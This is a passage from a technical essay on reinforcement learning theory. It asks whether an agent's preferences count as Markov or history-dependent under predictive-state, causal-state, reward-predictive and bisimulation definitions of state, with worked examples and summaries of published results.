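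The difference also affects what the agent can achieve. Suppose the lamp is off at the start and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that remembers pressing "on" will press it once and then wait, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 9 = 9.9. An agent that chooses only according to its predictive state must treat every step alike, because it is always in the same state. Its best policy is to press "on" at every step, which earns 0.9 each time and a discounted total of 9. With a camera, the predictive state is enough to earn 9.9.

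Even smaller changes can shift the line. If the agent can see an ordinary wall switch that stays up or down, the switch's position predicts what the agent will see when it looks there. There are two predictive states again, and the preference is Markov without any camera. If the camera breaks for good, the preference becomes history-dependent that day. And if the bulb can burn out unnoticed, the history of the agent without a camera gives only a probability that the lamp is on. Its preference is then no longer a function of its history, and resembles the hidden rewards that Kosoy wanted to exclude.

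This result looks absurd if predictive states are meant to tell us what a preference is about. People who leave a light on for someone else care about the light, whether or not they can see it. The result is more reasonable if predictive states are meant to describe what an agent can learn from experience, since only the agent with the camera can find out whether pressing the button works. Kosoy's definition of instrumental states makes the same distinction, because it starts from a fixed set of actions and observations. Shalizi and Moore's argument is therefore compatible with Kosoy's theorems. It shows that the theorems describe a state for each interface, and that the environment determines the state only after someone has chosen the interface.

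### Which features of the observer matter

An observer has many features besides its interface, and a state that depended on all of them would be little better than one a modeller invented. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) show in *AI in a vat* that an observer's intelligence need not matter. They want to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. They argue that a simulation for a simple robot can leave out quantum effects and the parts of the planet the robot can't reach. It has to reproduce only the agent's possible actions, the possible outcomes, and the probabilities that connect them. No agent with that interface, however intelligent, could then tell the simulation from the real world. The smallest model of this kind that is based only on the past is the ε-transducer.

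A simulation built on this principle for the agent without a camera would contain no lamp. The agent couldn't notice the omission, but the testers would have removed the only thing it wanted. The model fully accounts for the agent's experience without fully accounting for its preferences.

Crutchfield (1994) argues in *The Calculi of Emergence* that the structure an observer finds depends on how much data, memory and time it has, and especially on the kinds of model it can build. One example is a source with only two hidden states. Predicting its output exactly takes infinitely many causal states, so an observer that can build only finite lists of states can predict the output only approximately. An observer that can also use a counter needs just one state and the counter.

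Both accounts can be right. The counter describes the causal states more briefly without changing which histories belong together. Crutchfield's limited observer estimates that grouping incorrectly, but the grouping itself depends only on the interface and the true probabilities. A supporter of predictive states can therefore leave computing power out of the definition. Leaving out the interface is harder, because the obvious ways of trying to do so all make the interface larger.

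### Pooling every sensor

One response to the lamp example is that the agent without a camera has a poor view of a world that others can see. We could combine the sensors and actions of all agents into one interface and take its predictive states as the true states. If any agent has a camera in the next room, the lamp is then part of the state for all of them. The preference that the lamp be on becomes Markov for both agents, and they can no longer disagree about the building's state.

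The result still depends on who belongs to the pool and when. If nobody has a camera there until Tuesday, and nobody was going to look, the lamp becomes part of the state on Tuesday. Extra sensors also add distinctions to the state. A thermometer on the bulb would distinguish a lamp that was just switched on from one that had been burning for a while, so a preference that the lamp *have been* on for ten minutes could become Markov.

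Instruments can also interfere with one another. For example, a cold thermometer in a small jar of gas lowers the reading of a pressure gauge on the same jar. Gömöri and colleagues treat a measurement as an interaction that correlates sets of the instrument's microstates with sets of the system's microstates. Those sets of system microstates are the macrostates relative to that instrument. Macrostates are then relative to an observer but still objective, because the correlation is a physical fact. When two observers measure a system together, they may produce one common set of macrostates, two different sets, or no useful macrostates at all, depending on which combinations of microstates are physically possible. Observers therefore can't always pool their measurements by combining the macrostates each would find alone.

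A pooled state also has a practical disadvantage. Each agent can work out its own predictive state from its own history, which is one of the main attractions of the idea, but the agent without a camera may be unable to work out the pooled state. If the bulb is unreliable, that agent will have to estimate the lamp's condition as it would any hidden state.

### Allowing every possible experiment

A stronger response is to count every experiment that the laws of physics allow, whether or not anyone has the equipment. Kosoy already lets an agent's reward depend on what it *could* find out by opening a shutter. Here the agent could also walk into the next room or build a camera. The lamp is then always part of the state, regardless of what was installed on Tuesday, which removes the most embarrassing way the state depended on accidents.

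But "possible" needs limits, and different limits give different states. One limit is time, as the litre of gas shows. An observer who may take readings only once a year has a single state, while one who may take them every millisecond has many. Precision is another limit, and the observer's location is a third. The universe may contain lamps so far away that their light can never reach us, though an observer beside one could see it. If we count only experiments that *we* could carry out, our position still affects the state. But no single agent could perform every experiment open to any possible observer, so if we count them all, it is no longer clear whose future observations the state is meant to predict.

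More powerful experiments also put more information about the past into the state. A stolen bicycle and a purchased one look the same to the agent, but a laboratory might find the previous owner's fingerprints on the stolen one. If the laboratory's tests count, the two histories lead to different states, and a preference for not having stolen the bicycle can be Markov. Allowing more experiments therefore makes the state depend less on the agent's equipment, but it also leaves fewer preferences history-dependent, because more preferences about the past can be expressed as preferences about the present state.

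### Using the finest physical description

The last option is to drop observers and use the microstate of the whole system. Shalizi and Moore treat the microstate as Markov almost by definition, since it includes everything that could affect what happens next. The state then includes the lamp and everything else in the building, whether or not anyone can see them.

A state for one cubic centimetre of argon would need about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, which no agent could store or plan with. A state this detailed also does little to limit preferences, because even the round trip in Ngo's example never returns to its starting microstate.

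We have to make choices again when we express an ordinary preference, because nobody's wishes are about the positions of individual atoms. To say that someone wants the lamp to be on, we have to decide which microstates count as "on", including whether a faintly glowing filament is enough. This is the same freedom to move a boundary that made macrostates look subjective. We also have to decide how much of the world the system includes, since a lamp's microstate doesn't determine whether someone is about to cut the power to the building. Even if physics settled all of this, we would still have to ask separately whether the complete physical present records the whole past.

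## Whether rewards are among the things predicted

Once we have settled which actions and sensors an agent has, we still have to decide whether its reward counts as an observation. In Hutter's model, the environment sends a reward with every observation, so a state that predicts everything the agent receives must predict rewards too. The tests in a standard PSR cover only observations. A state is reward-inclusive if it must predict both observations and rewards, and reward-free if it must predict only observations.

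Using predictive states to separate Markov preferences from history-dependent ones causes problems whether or not the states predict rewards. If they do, every reward is Markov, so there is nothing to separate. Leaving rewards out makes the rewards of some ordinary tasks history-dependent.

### Why every reward becomes Markov

Let g(h, a) be any reward computed from the history h and the present action a. Add this reward to the observation, so that the agent receives a pair x = (o, r) after each action, with r = g(h, a). Two histories h and h′ in the same reward-inclusive state give the same probabilities for future pairs under every course of action, and so the same probabilities for the next reward after any action a. That reward is certain to be g(h, a) after h and g(h′, a) after h′, so the two values must be equal. The reward therefore depends only on the state and the action, which makes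 it Markov. If chance also affects the reward, the same argument shows that its expected value depends only on the state and the action.

The proof covers both arrangements that Kosoy describes as classical reinforcement learning, in which the agent either perceives the reward directly or computes it from the history so far. It uses no property of g, so it applies both to the coffee robot's reward and to Shah's reward for conforming to an arbitrary policy.

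For example, suppose an agent sees only a blank screen and can press a button or wait. It earns 1 for pressing at prime-numbered steps and for waiting at all other steps, and 0 otherwise. The reward-free predictive state never changes, because the screen is always blank. The reward-inclusive state is different at every step, because the primes never settle into a repeating pattern, so no two steps have the same future rewards. The reward is Markov in these infinitely many states, although the environment has only one state when rewards are left out.

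Adding the reward to the observation gave the agent no information that it couldn't already calculate. It only added distinctions to the state, and those distinctions make every reward Markov. We could still count the added distinctions and say that the prime-number reward needs far more preference memory than the coffee reward, which needs one bit.

### What researchers require of a state

None of this matters to someone who only wants a machine to do its task well, and much of the literature on learning states requires reward prediction outright. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) counts a summary of the history as an information state if it is sufficient for evaluating performance and also for predicting its own next value. *Informed POMDP* (2023) considers agents that receive extra information i during training. It proves that a summary f(h), which the agent updates step by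 step, is enough for optimal control if it predicts the reward together with the next piece of information:

p(r, i′ | h, a) = p(r, i′ | f(h), a)

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, list reward prediction as a condition of its own, next to predicting the next state or the next observation. They need it because a constant state predicts itself perfectly. They also show that reward information can enter a state indirectly. Suppose a state z predicts its own successor z′ and also determines Q(z, a), the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Then we can work out the expected reward by subtraction:

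R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max_{a′} Q(z′, a′)]

A designer who leaves rewards out of the predictions but trains the state to give optimal values therefore still gets a state that includes information about rewards.

In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train language models to predict what happens in text-based environments. They define the ideal state as one that predicts both observations and rewards, but in their experiments they train the model to predict a reward only where the environment reports it in the text, as some games do with the score.

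### A load that the agent can't feel

Researchers used to plan with PSRs by either assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of the core tests' probabilities or treating the reward as an extra observation. Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato asked in their 2021 paper, *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, which rewards a PSR can express when its tests cover only observations.

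The first result is that some rewards cannot be written as any function of the PSR's state, however complicated. Suppose a POMDP has many hidden states and many actions but a single observation. All histories then belong to one predictive state, so every function of the PSR's state is constant. The agent's actions can still change the belief state, and with it the expected reward. An example is the lamp in the next room, for an agent without a camera.

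Their second result gives a condition for rewards that are weighted sums. Write U for the table with a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test, whose entries are the tests' success probabilities from each state. Write R for the table of rewards, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each action. If b(h) is the belief state after history h, the expected rewards are b(h)·R. The PSR's state is b(h)·U, so a set of weights W gives the rewards b(h)·U·W. These match the true rewards after every history if

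U W = R

The rewards for each action must be a weighted sum of the columns of U. When the rank of U equals the number of hidden states, some choice of weights W always satisfies this. When the rank is lower, no W works for most rewards.

Baisero and Amato also state the converse, that a PSR can express the rewards only if the condition holds. Their proof assumes that the agent can reach every hidden state, which isn't enough. Suppose a fair coin, tossed once at the start, permanently fixes a hidden state, and the agent never learns the result. A reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails fails the condition, but the expected reward is 1/2 after every history, which a PSR can express. The converse holds when the agent's possible beliefs vary enough, as they do in the paper's main example.

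In that example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells. It picks up a load whenever it reaches the left end without one and drops it at the right end, earning 1 for each pick-up and each delivery. The agent sees one signal at the left end, another at the right end, and a third in the three cells between them. It can't see or feel the load. There are ten hidden states, since the agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load, but the rank is only 5. The probabilities of the five core tests, such as "go left and see the left-end signal", identify the cell. Each test has the same probability with a load as without one, so the PSR merges the ten states into five pairs.

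The reward depends on the distinction that the merger removes. At the left end an agent without a load earns 1 and an agent with a load earns 0, and at the right end the reverse holds. The best least-squares fit a PSR can give is a reward of 0.5 at both ends, with or without a load. Under this fitted reward and the problem's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that reaches one end and keeps pushing against the wall collects 0.5 at every step, or 10 in total, while shuttling yields about 2.7, so the best behaviour changes from carrying loads to standing at one end. Under the true reward, shuttling is worth about 5.4 to an agent that starts with a pick-up due, and standing still is worth at most 1.

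Baisero and Amato confirmed this with 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps each. They also searched 63 standard problems for other failures. Sixty came from a repository kept by Anthony Cassandra, and the others included the corridor and Littman and Sutton's float-reset problem. Eight failed the condition, and in all eight the worst error in the approximate reward was at least half the size of the largest true reward. They could solve six of the eight. The average totals, measured by the true reward, were:

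| Problem | Best policy for the true reward | Best policy for the PSR's reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| load/unload (the corridor) | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the corridor, planning with the approximate reward did worse than acting at random. The other 55 problems met the condition, so a reward-free state is enough for most of this collection, though it contains only small textbook problems. The condition tests only whether the reward is a weighted sum of the predictions in the state. A reward that fails could still be some other function of those predictions, so the eight failures may not all have history-dependent rewards. The corridor's reward is certainly history-dependent, because it differs between two histories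 with identical predictive states.

A supporter of the environment-first view could accept this conclusion. On Kosoy's account, a load that never affects an observation resembles the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and a robot that can't feel its load is unusual. But the agent in the corridor knows whether it has a load, because it remembers where it has been. Reward-free states put its preference for making deliveries in the same category as a preference for pressing a button at prime-numbered steps, and most people who distinguish Markov from history-dependent preferences would want to separate the two.

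### Predicting rewards without observing them

Baisero and Amato's repair, the reward-predictive state representation or R-PSR, adds expected rewards to the predictions that make up the state. It replaces tests with intents. An intent is a test q followed by one more action z, and the prediction for it is

r(qz | h) = P(q | h) × R(hq, z)

The prediction for an intent, which is a test followed by an action z, is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the expected reward for taking z afterwards. If the test is empty, the prediction is the expected reward for taking z now. To keep the ordinary predictions as well, Baisero and Amato add a token action that always has a reward of 1 and that the agent can never take. When the token comes last, the prediction for the intent is the probability that the test succeeds. The agent can then store a core set of intents and update them in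 nearly the same way as core tests.

An R-PSR can express the rewards of any POMDP with finitely many hidden states, and it never needs more predictions than there are hidden states. The corridor needs nine predictions instead of five. In all six problems that Baisero and Amato could solve, planning with the R-PSR did as well as planning with the POMDP.

Making rewards observable would also have restored the missing distinctions, but it changes the problem. Rewards are often available during training but not after deployment, which is why Ni and colleagues leave them out of the history. An agent that sees its rewards can also use them to discover hidden facts. In Kosoy's three-state example, such an agent would soon know which action was right. In an R-PSR, the expected reward stays at 1/2 after every history, because actions and observations alone never reveal the right action.

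When the agent can compute the reward from its own history, as in the corridor, the two methods group histories identically. The R-PSR is useful for planning, but it does not help distinguish Markov from history-dependent preferences, because every reward is Markov in the R-PSR built for it.

Later work separates reward prediction from the prediction of future states. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) trains a neural network to compress histories into states, using an objective with two terms. One term measures how well the state predicts the reward. The other penalises the network if the whole history predicts the next state better than the present state does. The network never has to predict an image. If both terms reach their ideal values, the states form a bisimulation of histories with rewards as labels.

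Freed and colleagues' tests included simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background. Their method scored 701 on average, against 599 for the best earlier method they compared. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, they looked up the states most similar to each video frame's state. Only 8% came from a frame with the same background scene, against 41% for a system that learns by reconstructing images. The theory doesn't guarantee that the network discards the background, because a state that kept the entire history would satisfy both terms as well. Freed and colleagues attribute the removal of the background to the limited capacity of their states.

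### One state for each goal

We could accept such states and give each goal its own, as Amir and colleagues recommend. Freed and colleagues acknowledge the practical drawback that their method discards whatever doesn't affect one particular reward, so a new reward requires learning the state again.

If every goal has its own state, every preference is also Markov, as with telic states. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup make a related point about the theory of learning in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that once an agent has to construct its own states, maximising reward is no longer enough as a guiding principle. They propose a second principle, coherence, which they describe as "a resonant coupling between the agent and the environment". They only sketch it, so it doesn't yet pick out a state.

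### One state for many goals

A less drastic option is to define the state for a whole class of rewards. Two histories may then share a state only if every reward in the class treats them alike, now and later. Rewards in the class are Markov by construction, but a reward outside it may be history-dependent, so the distinction has some meaning again.

The difficulty is how large to make the class. If it contains every reward that we can compute from histories, no two histories can share a state, because some reward pays 1 after one of them and 0 after the other. The state is then the whole history. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how quickly a similar class becomes too demanding. They call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if both models give the same result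 when we apply the Bellman equation to them. With |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, the transition tables that are equivalent to the true one form a set of dimension at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where m counts independent policies and k counts independent value functions. For a process the size of the corridor, with ten states and two actions, two policies are enough to cover the actions, and each new value function lowers the limit by 20. With ten value functions the limit is zero, and only the true transition table remains. Grimm and colleagues take the list of states as given, so their result can't say what the states should be. It does show that a model fit for every goal has to be a complete model.

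*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; research from 2018 to 2021) uses a smaller class of tasks, those whose rewards are weighted sums of a fixed list of outcomes, such as stepping on a green tile or a red one. One task might give 10 for green and −10 for red, and another 10 for green and −1 for red. The state consists of predictions of outcomes, so both tasks can use the same states, and a skill that an agent learns in one can carry over to the other.

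Vereecken and colleagues choose the outcomes because they matter to rewards. They also allow extra outcomes, such as bumping into a wall, and give them a weight of zero. The choice of outcomes therefore depends on what someone expects the tasks to be. Their states also record only the average outcomes of fixed sequences of actions, and the guarantee of optimal transfer holds only where reacting to events can't do better than a fixed plan.

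### Choosing the observables before the goal

The remaining option is to fix a list of observables without reference to any goal, and then ask whether each preference depends only on the resulting predictive state. Only this option avoids the circularity for every preference, because we define the state without using the preference we are classifying. Some preferences fail this test, and we can check why.

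Choosing this list amounts to choosing a class of goals, though one that is easier to defend. Suppose the class consists of every reward that depends only on the next observation. For each observation o, the class includes a reward of 1 when o appears and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that reward is the probability of o, so two histories can share a state only if they give every observation the same probability after every action. If the current state, action and observation must also determine the next state, the result is the reward-free predictive state. Reward-free states therefore favour goals about what the agent will observe over other goals.

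The drawback is that many sensible tasks, like the deliveries in the corridor, count as history-dependent. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such tasks are routine in robotics. The paper uses a fixed set of propositions to write tasks as temporal logic formulas, which can express instructions such as visiting one place before another. The rewards for these tasks are generally not Markov, so the method has to track the part of the formula that the robot hasn't yet satisfied.

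A game that displays its score has rewards among its observables, and nobody should remove them. But someone who dislikes the rule's result for the corridor could install a light that flashes with every pick-up and delivery. The flashes would make all ten states predict different futures, and the wish to make deliveries would become Markov. Adding the light amounts to adding the reward to the observation. To keep the line between Markov and history-dependent preferences from depending on the agent's goal, we have to fix the environment's instruments, as well as the list of observables, before we know what the agent wants.

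## Whether there is only one minimal state

The uniqueness theorem for causal states establishes a single minimal state only among summaries of the history, for one prediction task, and when two predictions count as the same only if they match exactly. Changing any of these conditions can change which state is smallest, even if the agent's instruments and the list of observables are fixed and nobody may change them to suit a preference.

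### Two hidden states, infinitely many predictive states

In the even process, the causal states match the states of the machine that produces the symbols. They do not match for the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a two-state machine that Travers and Crutchfield (2011) discuss in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*. In state A, the machine always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

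After a 0, the observer knows that the machine is in A. Each 1 that follows makes this less certain. The machine can produce n 1s in n + 1 ways, by staying in A throughout or by moving to B at any of the n steps. Each way has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the machine is now in B with probability n/(n + 1). It emits a 0 half the time in B and never in A, so

P(0 | n ones since the last 0) = n / (2(n + 1))

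For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this probability is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. Every count gives a different prediction, so the source has infinitely many causal states, one for each count. The machine spends half its time in each of its two states, so recording its current state takes one bit. Barnett and Crutchfield, who study a version of the source that also receives inputs, give the entropy of its causal states as about 2.71 bits.

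The rank of the source is only 2, because the row of test probabilities for any history is a weighted average of the rows for A and B. The tests "0" and "1" can serve as the core. The test "10" has probability 1/4 after every history, so if x is the chance of a 0 and the observer then sees a 1, the new chance is

x′ = 1 / (4(1 − x))

Starting from x = 0, this gives 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. An observer can therefore predict perfectly by storing one number, without counting the 1s, but that number can take infinitely many values.

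Sources with infinitely many causal states are common. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes them as the general rule when the same symbol can lead from one hidden state to two others. Its main example is a small machine called mess3, which has uncountably many causal states. The paper's algorithm estimated those states from data alone and located all of them using only two coordinates.

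### A reward that depends on which state we choose

Suppose an agent watching the two-state source gets a reward of 1 whenever the history ends in a 0 followed by five 1s, and no reward otherwise. This reward depends only on the causal state, so it counts as Markov under the proposal.

The reward isn't a function of the machine's hidden state. After five 1s, the machine is in A with probability 1/6 and in B with probability 5/6, and it can also be in either state after four 1s or six. The reward also isn't a weighted sum of the two core predictions. Any such sum is a straight-line function of the chance of a 0, so a sum that is zero after no 1s and after one 1 is zero everywhere.

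Kosoy's requirement that rewards be affine excludes the reward for the same reason. Suppose a lottery gives the agent a source that has just produced four 1s, with probability 5/12, or one that has just produced six, with probability 7/12. The chance of a 0 is then

5/12 × 2/5 + 7/12 × 3/7 = 5/12

which is also the chance after five 1s. Since the rank is 2, every other prediction matches too. An affine reward that pays nothing after four 1s and nothing after six must therefore pay nothing after five. The preference is Markov if we use the causal states, but it is not an instrumental reward.

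### Generators and predictors

The two-state machine generates the symbols, but an observer can't use its states to predict them, because the symbols don't reveal which state it is in. A model is unifilar if its present state and the next symbol together determine its next state. The even process's machine is unifilar, so an observer who has identified its state can follow it from then on. The other source's machine is not unifilar. A 1 from state A may leave it in A or in B, so the observer loses track of the state immediately after each 0.

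Travers and Crutchfield prove, for processes with finitely many causal states, that the minimal model is unique among unifilar models whose states all make different predictions. Both conditions are necessary. They give a four-state unifilar model of a process in which every other symbol is a 1 and the rest are random. The four states form two pairs, and the states in each pair make the same predictions, so two states are enough. Without unifilarity, any process that a hidden machine can generate has infinitely many different models. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) likewise describes the set of predictive states as minimal only among unifilar models.

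The smallest generator, another candidate for the state, may not be unique either. In the golden mean process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) describes a continuous family of two-state machines that all generate this process, one for each z from 1/2 to 1, where z is the probability of emitting a 0 in state A.

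Being in A means the last symbol was a 1 when z = 1/2, and that the next symbol will be a 0 when z = 1. A reward for being in A would therefore concern the past in one machine and the future in the other, although the two machines produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Choosing the machine with the least entropy doesn't single one out, because the two at the ends of the family tie at 0.918 bits. Ellison and colleagues report that nobody has found a standard form for generators that aren't unifilar.

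Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, classify the models of a process partly by whether an observer can work out the model's present state from the symbols. A supporter of predictive states can use this to answer the objection, because a state was supposed to summarize the history, and the hidden state of the two-state source does not. Rosas and colleagues add that whatever model an optimal predictor starts with, its beliefs must eventually refine to the states of the ε-transducer.

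This is a good answer to the question of what an agent should remember, but a less convincing account of the environment's true state. Someone who looked inside the environment would find a machine with two states, neither of which is "five 1s since the last 0".

### Predicting the environment, the agent or both

If we consider only summaries of the history, we still have to decide what they should predict. Baltieri and colleagues separate three tasks, each with its own minimal states: predicting observations from actions, predicting actions from observations, and predicting both together as they will actually occur.

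In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The action *reset* replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and *hold* leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong, say 10% of the time. If the agent resets and then holds repeatedly, and every reading is 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9 to 1 after the first reading, 81 to 1 after the second, 729 to 1 after the third, and so on. Each of these odds gives a different probability that the next reading after a hold will be 1. A state that predicts the readings under every course of action must therefore distinguish infinitely many cases.

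The agent is a simple controller that never holds for long. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds a second time before it resets again, and otherwise it resets immediately. The minimal states for the different tasks are:

| Task | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Predict readings under every possible course of action | infinitely many |
| Predict the controller's actions under every possible sequence of readings | 3 |
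| Predict actions and readings as they actually occur | 5 |
| Predict readings only under actions this controller could take | 6 |

The controller's three states are "about to reset", "about to hold for the first time" and "about to hold again". The joint process splits each of the last two according to the first reading after the reset. It doesn't split "about to reset", because the reset will erase the bit. The restricted model in the last row has the same five states and a sixth. After an action that the controller would never take at that point, the model outputs a special error symbol and moves to the sixth state, which outputs only that symbol from then on.

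Baltieri and colleagues prove that the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint process. Apart from the error state, each of its states is a group of joint states. The unrestricted environment model has no such connection to the joint process in general.

The restricted model is finite, but it separates some histories that the infinite, unrestricted model merges. Suppose the readings after a reset and a hold are 1 and then 0 in one history, and 0 and then 1 in another. The readings cancel out in both, leaving the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two histories give the same predictions under every course of action and the unrestricted model merges them. The controller resets after the first history and holds again after the second, so the restricted model separates them. A reward for being about to hold a second time is therefore Markov in the restricted model and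 history-dependent in the unrestricted one.

Conversely, some preferences are Markov only in the unrestricted model, such as a reward equal to the probability that the bit is 1. After the readings 1 and then 0, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after two 0s the odds are 81 to 1 that it is 0. The controller resets in both cases, so the restricted model merges them even though their rewards differ.

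The proposal requires two histories to agree under *every* future course of action, so it selects the infinite model. This requirement is reasonable because an agent deciding what to do has to compare actions it won't end up taking. It also avoids a circularity. If the state depended on the agent's behaviour, we would have to know that behaviour before we could call a preference Markov, and then we could hardly use the Markov property to predict it.

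In practice, though, the evidence often comes from records of the agent's own behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact state learned from such records may describe the agent and environment together and reveal little about how the environment would respond to other actions. For example, an engineer who studied only this controller's records would never see three holds in a row.

### Forwards and backwards in time

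Predictive states also depend on a choice of time direction. We could instead group futures by what we can infer from them about the past, which gives the reverse causal states. Ellison and colleagues show that the two constructions can need different amounts of memory, even for very simple processes.

One of their examples has three symbols. After a 0 or a 2, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, it is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Histories that end in 0 or 2 give the same predictions, so there are two forward causal states, and their entropy is 1 bit.

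Each of the three symbols gives different information about what came before it. A 0 must have followed a 0 or a 2, with equal probability, and a 2 must have followed a 1. A 1 may have followed any of the three symbols. There are therefore three reverse causal states, with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

The difference can be much greater. In another example, a machine in its first state emits 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and moves to its second state only after a 2. In the second state, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to the first, with equal probability. The most recent 0 or 2 reveals the present state, so there are two forward causal states.

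Suppose someone sees a future that begins with k 1s and then a 0, and wants to know which state the machine started in. Each 1 has probability 1/2 in the second state and 1/3 in the first, so the odds in favour of the second state are (3/2)ᵏ to 1. These odds are different for every k, so there are infinitely many reverse causal states. The entropy is about 0.971 bits forwards and 1.589 bits backwards.

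Ellison and colleagues also surveyed millions of small machines in which each state's possible symbols are equally likely. More than 98% produced a process that is statistically different when run backwards. The two directions can still need the same amount of memory. For example, a process that repeats ABC forever repeats CBA in reverse, but it needs three states in either direction.

This objection to the proposal is weaker than the others. Reverse causal states are groups of futures, so they aren't a rival way to group histories. But they show that no single minimal description of a process suits every question about it. Rosas and colleagues suggest using separate backward-looking models to trace how an undesirable event came about.

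### A difference of one part in a billion

Causal states and bisimulation both require exact equality. Suppose the agent now picks one of the two motors in the earlier machine at the start, and the machine never switches. Running the machine jams motor 1 with probability 0.1 and motor 2 with probability 0.1 + 10⁻⁹. The agent observes only whether the machine is working or jammed.

If the two probabilities were equal, the choice of motor would not affect any prediction, and a preference for motor 1 would be history-dependent. The extra billionth puts the two motors in different predictive states, so the preference is Markov. But the agent would need around 10¹⁷ runs to notice the difference, or about three billion years at one run a second.

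The preference can even be an instrumental reward in Kosoy's sense. The agent can estimate a reward of 1 for motor 1 and 0 for motor 2 from a single run by assigning a score of about 100 million if the machine works and about −900 million if it jams. These scores average to the right rewards, but no agent could learn much from them.

Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no question of bisimulation with a distance between states:

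d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c K(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. K is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much later differences count. The distance appears on both sides of the equation, but there is only one solution, which we can find by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

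The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it changes gradually as the probabilities change. If c is at least the discount factor, the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

Suppose running a working machine earns 1 and both c and the discount factor are 0.9. The distance between working on motor 1 and working on motor 2 is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the optimal values differ by about 8 × 10⁻⁹. If motor 2 jams with probability 0.2 instead, the distance grows to about 2.9, and the optimal values are 9.17 and 8.47, a difference of 0.70. The distance can be several times larger than the difference in value it bounds.

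It also takes a lot of computation. In the tests by Ferns and colleagues, the exact method did not finish on grids with 100 and 196 states. A version that estimated each distribution from ten samples did finish, and on the smaller problems its results were almost as good.

### How close is close enough

To get states from a distance, someone has to decide which distances to ignore. Ferns and colleagues try two methods. One keeps merging the closest groups until a chosen number remains. The other adds a state to a group if its distance from any member is below a threshold ε. The environment determines neither the number of groups nor the threshold.

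If we merge histories whose predictions differ by less than some threshold, there can be more than one way to group them, as the two-state source shows. Suppose we ignore any difference below 0.02 in the chance that the next symbol is a 0. That chance is 0.400 after four 1s, 0.417 after five and 0.429 after six. We can group five with four or with six, but not with both, because four and six differ by 0.029. Nothing about the source favours either choice. Requiring exact equality avoids this problem, because two chances that both equal a third also equal each other.

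The threshold rule of Ferns and colleagues avoids the choice by grouping histories that are linked by a chain in which each is within the threshold of the next. Every history with four or more 1s falls into one group, in which the chance of a 0 ranges from 0.4 to almost 0.5. The reward for exactly five 1s, which was Markov in the causal states, is history-dependent in these groups. With a threshold of 0.001, the reward would be Markov again.

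Rosas treats the problem as one of compression. A simplified state retains some information about the original state and introduces some distortion, which Rosas measures with a distance like the one above. When only states are simplified and not actions, the method minimises

information retained + β × average distortion

The parameter β takes the place of the threshold, and a larger β gives a finer state. If the method allows no distortion and assigns each original state to only one simplified state, it recovers ordinary bisimulation.

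Rosas also proposes a rule for changing the resolution during learning. It relies on a bound on the error in the estimated optimal values:

error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learning error of 0.5 and an abstraction error of 0.05, the bound is 5.5. If the agent reduces its learning error to 0.05, the bound falls to 1. Rosas's rule switches to a finer state at that point, since even perfect learning could only reduce the bound to 0.5.

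This is a sensible way to choose a tolerance, but it makes the right tolerance depend on how much the agent has learned and on the rewards it is learning to collect. A reward-free version could compare the probabilities of observations instead. Someone would still have to decide how much each observation matters, because a change of 0.001 in the chance of an explosion matters much more than the same change in the chance of rain.

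## Past events that no longer predict anything

A tolerance matters only for histories whose predictions differ a little. Some past events are predictively inert, meaning they do not change the probability of any future observation under any course of action. Two histories that differ only in such an event belong to the same predictive state, so the state does not show whether the event happened.

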